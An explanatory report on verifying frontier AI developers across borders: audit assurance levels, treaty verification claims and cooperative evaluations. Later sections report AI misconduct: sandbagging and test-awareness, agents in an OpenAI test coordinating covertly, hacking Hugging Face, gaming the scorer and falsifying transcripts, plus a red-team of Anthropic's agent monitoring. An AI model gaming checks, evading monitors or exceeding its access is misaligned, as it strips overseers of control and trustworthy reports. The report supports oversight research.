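# Verification requirements for international evaluation of frontier AI developers

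## What it means to evaluate an AI developer across borders

In an international evaluation of a frontier AI developer, evaluators who answer to another country or to an international body assess a company that builds the most capable AI models. They may study what a model can do (such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network), the safeguards around it, or the company's conduct. Government institutes and private organisations already do this kind of work, almost always with the company's consent and help. The results would matter more under an agreement between rival states to limit dangerous AI, because each side would hold back only if it could tell that the other was holding back too.

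*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A frontier AI developer is an organization that trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do. It is usually a company, but it could be a non-profit or a government. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count.

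### From chips to a released model

Frontier models are trained in data centres that hold large numbers of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) defines large-scale AI development as work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and reports that the leading projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

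During the training run, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. When the run ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model, stored as a very large file that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. Developers usually then train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. A model therefore exists in many versions, and a test result applies to the version the tester had.

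Staff normally use a new model inside the company before anyone else does. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might never release a dangerous system publicly, and instead keep it for internal use or offer it with fewer guardrails to selected customers. When they do release a model, most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that outsiders can run it themselves.

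Large data centres take up land and draw a great deal of electricity, so satellites and intelligence services can find many of them. It is much harder for outsiders to tell what the chips inside are doing. A photograph of a data centre looks the same whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states have no reliable way to learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation.

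The released product is at the other end, and anyone with an account can query it. Baker and colleagues list the limits of such testing. It would not reveal a deployment the developer keeps private, such as a disinformation operation or a cyberattack. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their prompts or internet addresses and serve them special answers, though they grant that recognising testers may be difficult. Testers can also learn little from a product's answers about its history, such as whether a missing safeguard never worked or someone later trained it away.

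### Evaluation, audit and verification

A company might tell a regulator that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before release. Three activities are relevant to this claim, and people often don't distinguish between them in everyday usage.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. For example, an evaluator might ask the model how to obtain and grow a pathogen, or might compare how far untrained people get on a laboratory task with and without the model's help (a difference specialists call "uplift"). The result is a measurement of one version of the model under one set of conditions. It does not show whether the company's claim is true, because that claim is about what the company did and when.

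Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor would want the logs of the biological test, evidence that the company released the same version it tested, interviews with the people who ran the test, and an account of how the results affected the decision to release. The auditor might also conclude that the company did the test as stated but did it badly.

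Verification is narrower than evaluation because it only checks whether a specific claim is true. If a company says it tested a model before release, and it ran a feeble test the day before, a verifier would have to report the claim as true. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as combining verification of a developer's claims with evaluation of its practices against standards.

In writing about treaties, "verification" has a more adversarial meaning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A treaty verifier has to consider that the logs may be forged and that staff may have rehearsed their answers.

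### What an evaluator can reach

An evaluator with black-box access sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. One with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. Brundage and colleagues found in a survey of current practice that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer. A few government institutes had also examined internal documents and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

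Developers have reason to limit access to their models' weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the cost of training it, and a host state (the state on whose territory the developer or its data centres lie) may see a foreign inspector with access to the weights as a threat to its security. White-box access would have limits too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that present techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party. An inspector who has studied one set of weights also needs some reason to believe that the same weights are running in the data centre.

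One proposed answer to that last difficulty is attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code and data it is running. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, a feature called secure boot prevents a chip from running any system software except an approved version. That software signs messages with a secret key, which the chip holds and its owner cannot read. A message might state that weights with a certain digital fingerprint produced certain answers to the biological test. If the chips that serve customers later sign messages reporting the same fingerprint, the inspector can connect the test to the product. This works only if nobody can tamper with the chips unnoticed, and Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could defeat the versions now on the market.

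### Who evaluates now

Developers do most of the testing themselves and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Their teams know the models best, but they work for companies that want to release on time, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a structural conflict of interest.

Private evaluators supply a second opinion. For example, the non-profit METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Other firms build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale published with the US government's evaluation centre to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Private evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and rely on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

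Governments entered the field in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has changed its name twice and since October 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" here means AI; President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the phrase, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Both institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues.

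According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate also covers the systems of adversary countries. For example, CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. Published weights allow this kind of evaluation without the developer's help, but they provide no information about models the developer has not released.

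*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026, describes an American centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it attention and funds. A foreign government that had to rely on the centre's findings about an American developer would have a further worry, because the centre is part of the American government.

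An international network links the institutes. Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and established it that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. After members met in San Diego in December 2025, the group took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

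Members have run joint tests, and in 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep records. This advice is useful for measuring a model well, but it depends on the developer having supplied the right model.

### Verifier and verified

Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security to describe the roles in an agreement between states. A Prover tries to show that it is keeping the rules, and a Verifier checks. The Prover could be a company or the host state, which would answer for the companies on its territory. The Verifier could be a foreign government or an international body. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of Verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks many states, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other.

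Harack and colleagues note that a state may have to conduct inspections and host them at the same time. Under an agreement between the United States and China, for example, each country might inspect the other's developers. Each government would then have reasons to want deep access abroad and shallow access at home. A host state could also side with the developer, and it can hide information in ways no company can, including by silencing witnesses.

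Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations that own or use large numbers of AI chips would first declare what they have and how they use it, by technical means that keep the contents secret. The verifier would then check that each declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the rules required.

Suppose the claim about biological weapons became a treaty obligation, much like one that Baker and colleagues use as an illustration. Developers would have to test every frontier model for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. To check correctness, the verifier would establish that the developer trained the model it described and that the test results came from that model. Completeness is harder to check, because the verifier would have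 to establish that the developer left nothing out. The developer might have trained a second model on chips that it reported as busy with other work, or on chips in a building that it never reported. Baker and colleagues observe that even a verifier with perfect tests could be unaware of a hidden model that should undergo them. A developer that wanted to cheat would look for the check least likely to catch it, so the regime would be roughly as good as its weakest part.

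Proposals for verification concentrate on computing because chips are physical things that inspectors can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Computing is called declared if the developer has reported it to the verifier, and undeclared otherwise. Scher and Thiergart argue that where suitable technology is lacking, physical inspection of data centres can often take its place.

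Harack and colleagues call this kind of inspection cooperative verification because it needs the Prover to take part. A state may take part and still intend to deceive the inspectors. Today's evaluations by institutes and private evaluators are cooperative in a stronger sense, since their conclusions hold only if the developer is not deliberately deceiving the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how far an audit depends on such trust. The far end is a verification-based regime, whose conclusions would hold even against an adversarial developer, one that conceals, falsifies or selectively discloses information in order to pass, alone or with its government's help. What would have to change in access to models, control of hardware and law if the evaluator could no longer assume that the developer is honest?

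## What each kind of regime assumes about the developer

Evaluators who cannot assume honesty have to decide how much dishonesty to plan for. A method that works well with a careless company may be useless against one that forges its records, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of conduct.

An honest and careful developer gives evaluators the right model and accurate records. A negligent developer means well but skips tests, loses records or does not know what all its teams are doing. A selective developer says nothing false but reports only the favourable results. A deceptive developer lies, and might forge logs, hand over a tamer model than the one it sells, or hide a training run. A deceptive developer with state help does the same things with the backing of a government, which may control the site, the witnesses and perhaps some of the chip suppliers. The same company can be honest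 and careful about biological tests but selective in what it reports about security breaches.

### Assumptions that remain when the developer is honest

A developer can be honest and still have an unsafe model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks (proxy tasks) that would show the relevant ability, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer delays release or further training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the evaluators infer that it is probably safe.

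Inferring that a model cannot cause harm because it fails proxy tasks requires three assumptions: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm, any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy, and the evaluators have got the model's best performance. The third is false if the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is human misuse, since evaluators can consult experts on what criminals would try and can test a version of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to justify them when the worry is a model acting on its own, because it might find routes to harm that no person had considered.

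Forecasts about models that do not exist yet need seven more assumptions. One is that a warning sign, such as skill at a simpler task, would appear early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability emerges. Nobody can currently establish this, because no method predicts whether the sign will come first or by how long.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind any safety case that relies on evaluations, with a justification for each, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger, or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. This would be useful under any regime, because an evaluator who has the right model can still test it badly.

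Only one of the ten assumptions touches on the developer's honesty. It concerns whether evaluators can track all the inputs to new models, such as computing, data and algorithms. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. For an evaluation between rival states, the list would need to start with two premises they leave unstated: that the developer supplied the model it claims to have supplied, and that it has no other model the evaluators should have seen.

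An honest developer can also mislead evaluators by accident. Brundage and colleagues warn about audits that treat one part of a company as representative of the whole. A favourable finding about the main product may reveal little about research versions, previews for partners, or internal tools with wider permissions. The same weights can become riskier when engineers relax a filter or connect a new tool, so a finding may be out of date within weeks. A dishonest developer could exploit these gaps by steering evaluators toward its safest product.

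### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, distinguish error (unintentional misstatement) from fraud (intentional deception). Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may detect errors but are less likely to detect fraud.

At AAL-1, a small team examines one AI system, typically for a few weeks. It queries several versions of the model with safety filters on and off, and reads the model's written reasoning and a limited set of internal documents. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the developer's stated policies and its documentation. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The team accepts the developer's statements largely at face value,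 so it would miss any intentional concealment. It would also miss differences between written procedures and what staff actually do, so AAL-1 starts to fail even when a developer is merely negligent.

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditors interview staff in several departments, read records of decisions and past incidents, sample the logs, and review how the company allocated its computing. They get "grey-box" access, which includes some of the model's internal outputs, such as the scores it gives to possible next words, but not full access to its workings. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that they are studying the model the company has deployed. This should catch negligence and, at least in the areas the auditors sample, a developer that reported only its best test results. But the auditors assume that those areas are representative and that the company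 is not actively deceiving them. They would miss undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the access that Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive audit scope called for in the literature.

AAL-3 is an ongoing arrangement that lasts for years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine any system or decision, and can read internal communications about safety as staff write them. Automated monitors track model behaviour and computing use. Several accredited organisations take part, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues expect such auditors to detect most concealment, including a major undisclosed training run if the accounting for computing is good enough. The auditors still assume that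 the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company acting alone would probably struggle to deceive them, but a state that could tamper with the monitors or arrange for several parties to collude might succeed.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues intend this level to give "treaty-grade" confirmation and name cooperation between the United States and China on safety standards as a possible use. Auditors could inspect training data and weights, visit facilities at short notice, take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Several teams would work with no shared dependencies, so that one compromised tool could not mislead them all. Specialists would also attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. Governments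 would probably have to take part, because some of the information would concern national security. Even so, the auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion, an unknown flaw in the cryptography, or chips compromised before they reached the data centre.

The table gives the costs and dates that Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026. The last column relates the five kinds of conduct to what they say auditors would miss.

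| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible | What auditors still assume | Conduct likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | The company's statements are largely true | Some negligence, and anything worse |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | No active deception; sampled areas are representative | Deception |
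| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Monitoring works; one auditor is honest and competent | Deception with state help |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | No wholly new evasion; no hidden flaws in chips or cryptography | A state that finds or plants such a flaw |

These are loose estimates. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods then available. They also acknowledge that much of their analysis assumes a developed, largely Western setting, and that they did not address the cultural and political difficulties of auditing in a country such as China. This is a considerable gap because the framework's top level is meant for agreements with China.

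The date for AAL-2 has already passed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two assessments in 2026 in which outsiders worked inside a frontier developer. One person from METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. Both assessments were far shorter and narrower than AAL-2 requires.

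Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to become continuous, with evaluators seeing what the company's own risk assessors see. This access would expose much negligence and selective reporting. It would be less effective against deception, because a company that hides a project from its own safety staff would also hide it from the evaluators.

### Four claims a verifier has to check

The assurance levels describe how hard auditors look. Baker and colleagues start instead from what would have to be true if a developer or a state were keeping the rules. They adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses and arrived at four claims:

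1. The developer used its declared computing in the way it claimed.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The declarations account for all large-scale use of AI chips in known data centres.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that is large enough for a violation.

If all four are true, no large-scale violation has taken place, because every large use of AI chips was declared and compliant. In practice, a verifier will never be certain of any of them and might settle for, say, 90% confidence in each.

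Checking how a developer used its chips is separate from checking the properties of its models, because a developer can break the rules without lying. It might truthfully declare training data that includes banned biological sequences and hope the verifier overlooks them, or openly declare that it has deployed a model and hope nobody notices the missing approval. A good evaluation would catch these violations, provided the declaration is accurate.

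Cooperative evaluation mostly checks whether a model has the required properties. At AAL-1, evaluators measure the abilities of whatever model the company supplied and take the other three claims on trust. Public frameworks often require no more than this. *Position* (2026), a paper on why behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands, sorts such frameworks by the kind of access their accepted evidence assumes. It lists behavioural testing for the OECD's Recommendation on AI and Singapore's framework for generative AI.

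At AAL-2, auditors partly check that the company did what it declared by confirming that they tested the deployed model. They also see records of computing use, but the company produced those records, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at lower levels will have to take claims about computing on trust. Auditors do not account for the computing in known data centres themselves until AAL-3.

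Hidden data centres are the hardest to cover because an audit starts with a company, and a government could build a secret facility staffed by people who work for no audited firm. An AAL-4 audit might attract a whistleblower who knows about the facility, but searching a whole country for undeclared chips requires intelligence agencies and inspectors with legal access to its territory. Baker and colleagues include this search in their framework because they want to verify what every actor in a state is doing.

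A regime is roughly as good as its weakest check. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a forbidden property 90% of the time, an unreported training run in a known data centre 90% of the time, and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. A developer that knew these rates and wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, and the regime would catch it about 30% of the time. Better tests of declared models would not change that figure.

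This weakest-link rule is an approximation. A secret data centre is expensive, so a cheat might prefer a cheaper method that is more likely to be detected. A cheat might also split a violation between known and hidden data centres so that neither part is large enough to count. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the threshold for each check below the one for the whole agreement, for example at half of it.

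Some serious violations need very little computing, so an accounting of chips would miss them. For example, someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature. Brundage and colleagues give both examples to show why it is so hard to prove that a developer has left nothing out.

### How much a clean report proves

To illustrate what these gaps mean for a foreign government, suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is concealing a violation, and then reads a clean report on that developer from the evaluators.

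Suppose a cooperative evaluation gives clean reports to 95% of honest developers, and also to 95% of developers that are concealing a violation, because the evaluators never look where the violation is. If 900 of 1,000 developers are honest and 100 are concealing a violation, then 855 honest developers and 95 concealers get clean reports. Concealers make up 10% of the 950 developers with clean reports, the same share as among all 1,000, so the government has learned nothing about concealment.

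Now suppose the regime catches 80% of violators. Then 20 of the 100 concealers get a clean report, as do the same 855 honest developers. The chance that a developer with a clean report is concealing a violation falls to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

In general, if *p* is the initial chance of a concealed violation, *d* is the share of violators that the regime catches, and *c* is the share of honest developers that get a clean report, then the chance of a violation after a clean report is:

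*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

A clean report from a cooperative evaluation is still useful evidence about the abilities of the model the developer supplied, and about whether the developer is careless, since careless developers presumably fail more often. But if a developer with something to hide passes as easily as one without, the report is no evidence about concealment.

The result also depends on how likely the government thought a violation was before the report. A rival government that started at 50% would still put the chance of a violation at about 17% after a clean report from a regime that catches 80% of violators. To get down to 2.3%, it would need a regime that catches about 98%. If a violator can choose a method that the regime detects only 30% of the time, a clean report lowers an initial estimate of 10% only to about 7.6%.

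False alarms also matter. In the example, 45 honest developers fail to get a clean report, along with the 80 violators that the regime catches. More than a third of the bad reports are about honest developers, so a government that treated every bad report as proof of cheating would often be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response to ambiguous findings. The verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate a particular point, then demand more intrusive checks. Temporary pauses of data centres and partial penalties would come later.

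### Planning for a state that cheats

A regime that catches 80% of dishonest companies might catch far fewer dishonest states. Scher and Thiergart plan for governments that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. These governments would employ the most capable state hackers, who would have physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart want checks that make cheating far harder, for example by making a banned training run take over a hundred times as long. Weaker checks could still help if a verifier combined several.

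The industry's current practices are a poor guide to how a state might evade a treaty. Without restrictions, developers are likely to do their largest training runs in a few big data centres. Scher and Thiergart caution that a state would not necessarily have to do the same. Companies may avoid spreading a run over many sites because it costs more, but a state evading a treaty might accept the extra cost and use sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The verifier might then have to monitor fairly small data centres.

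Several of the checks need the inspected state to take part, but none requires trusting what it says. For example, if the state declares where its chips are, inspectors go there and count them.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, which looks low against an opponent willing to spend billions. That budget would have to cover several independent teams, frequent unannounced inspections and constant attempts to break the verification system. Equipment may also be expensive, since Baker and colleagues note that a regime relying on security features inside the chips might have to replace insecure chips.

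A verifier that finds a violation may also struggle to tell whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could require the host government to report violations, since it is better placed than a foreign verifier to notice what its own companies are doing. If the foreign verifier then found a violation that the host had never reported, this could indicate that the host was complicit. This inference is unreliable, because the host may just have supervised its companies poorly.

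### The cost of assuming bad faith

Treating a developer as a possible liar has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues describe several that arise even in cooperative assessments. On-site evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task. Developers may fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties that harm their reputation or lead to legal trouble, and the work takes up staff time. All of these problems would get worse with deeper access. Baker and colleagues add that verification without adequate restraint could hinder innovation and centralise information and power.

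An adversarial regime might also damage the relationship between inspectors and the developer. Engineers who would speak freely to a visiting colleague may say very little to an inspector who is looking for lies, so inspectors could miss some of what they would learn under a cooperative regime.

The two kinds of regime could treat a developer's refusal to share information very differently. Charnock and colleagues recommend arrangements under which a developer could deny a request for information if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. Baker and colleagues observe that under an international agreement, a verifier could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has committed a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A company with a genuine secret to protect would find this presumption hard to accept unless inspectors could determine whether there was a violation without seeing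 the secret.

The main reply to this objection is that verification benefits honest developers. In the example with a 10% initial suspicion, an honest developer gains nothing by passing a cooperative evaluation, because developers concealing violations pass just as often. If it passes a test that catches 80% of violators, the suspicion drops to 2.3%. An honest developer can show its honesty only by taking a test that a dishonest one would probably fail. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about states, arguing that verification allows meaningful coordination despite substantial distrust.

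Baker and colleagues make a commercial version of the argument. When they wrote in 2025, the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, which affected harmless uses as well as military ones. If buyers could prove how they used the chips, American companies might be able to sell more of them and the government could still achieve its security aims.

The reply is strongest for states that already distrust each other, since they have little goodwill to lose. It is weaker for a company and its own regulator, where a cheaper audit that assumes good faith may be enough. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and see a use for higher levels where the risks are more serious or the rewards for cutting corners are large.

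The reply also assumes that a verifier can test a developer's honesty without taking its secrets. The information a rival needs for reassurance is often the information a developer most needs to protect, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. They suggest vetting the auditors carefully and dividing sensitive information among them. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but these proofs are not yet efficient enough to use at scale. Until such methods improve, an honest state may have to reveal more than it wants to, because a rival would have no good way to tell whether a state that refused was honest or cheating.

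## The record of evaluations that rely on cooperation

Until 2026, an outside evaluation of a frontier model usually meant testing one version of it shortly before release. The developer picked a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and let evaluators send it prompts. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes got more, such as a version that does not refuse dangerous requests or a model in use only inside the company. The developer also decided whether a test would happen at all. In their published safety policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it when available and feasible.

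UK AISI has said that testing is worthwhile when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. It would also test when a developer makes a big change to a released system, such as letting it search the web, and when outsiders find new ways to draw out a model's abilities. The institute can watch for changes to released systems and for new methods at least partly by itself, but it depends on the developer to say when a model still in training is worth testing. These tests already cross a border, since AISI is part of the British government and most leading developers are American, but the two countries are allies and the companies take part voluntarily.

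Publication rules vary between arrangements. For example, the non-profit SecureBio does narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Such a veto can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators do 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 20. If developers block 15 of those 20 reports, the public sees 85 reports, and only 5 of them (about 6%) describe a serious problem.

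Testing the final version also has weaknesses unrelated to dishonesty. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. On this last problem, Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that the share of cases in which the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. They add that a model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and later learn to hide them, so evaluators who see only the finished model could miss them.

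METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more than the testing of one product. METR asked whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor.) METR drew on its own tests, public documents and information from the companies, but it could test only the unreleased models that the participants chose to share. It also found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their own computing, as Charnock and colleagues mention in a footnote. If an agreement required developers to declare their computing, a company with poor records might unintentionally submit a false declaration.

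### Agreement on method between institutes

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers several reasons why two competent teams, such as institutes in a joint test, might get different scores from the same model.

The teams may have used different prompts or settings, and may have marked the answers differently, particularly if another AI model did the marking. The network advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should adjust the prompts over several runs and record each change. They should also check automatic marking against human judgement on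 a representative sample, and allow for the possibility that a model saw the test questions in training.

OpenAI also points out that an agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. Two institutes testing the same model with different harnesses could therefore reach different conclusions about what it can do.

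The guidance covers only existing automated tests, most of which measure ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and how to interpret results. The network says it may address some of these areas later. Starting with the simplest kind of test is reasonable for a body that wants to help new evaluators.

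Better agreement on method would help any verifier, since rivals who measured the same model differently would dispute the results. But if a developer gave all ten members of the network the same tamer version of its model, well-run tests would produce ten matching results that were all wrong about the model it was actually using.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that Anthropic staff answered his questions throughout.

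Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks. It was much less likely to catch any particular attack, and he suspected that roughly 5 to 20 basic flaws remained.

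The agents' lack of skill partly reassured Rein. He gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked them to tell which was which. The best agent was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90%, but on only 12 of the ideas, so the comparison is rough. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring came from the agents not knowing how it worked. This would no longer hold if a future model learned the details in training.

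Before this exercise, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that its monitoring worked. Rein could test it himself, and he found flaws the company had missed. But he examined only part of the system, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account mentions no assessment of how staff review the alerts. He also had to assume that the system he was shown covered the company's real work, because an exercise of this kind could not reveal a project that Anthropic ran elsewhere.

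Few people could read the full results. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May 2026. A foreign government would have had to rely on METR's summary of a report that most of METR's staff had not seen in full.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

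The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 7% of the agents' transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, they did so only in small experiments.

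OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. They also left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. A regulator would probably have started with several of the omitted topics.

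The investigators could not send prompts to the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data but could request more, and OpenAI provided more several times. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

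For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way can be misleading because it leaves out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that used the board. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

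This small test checked for completeness by comparing one record with another, and verifiers could use the same method on a larger scale. It worked here because OpenAI was cooperating. Both records came from OpenAI, and a company that wanted to hide some of the agents could have removed them from both.

The material was far too much for three people to read in the time available, so they needed AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by these agents. A verifier from a rival state would want to bring its own model, and would need somewhere secure to run it on the developer's data.

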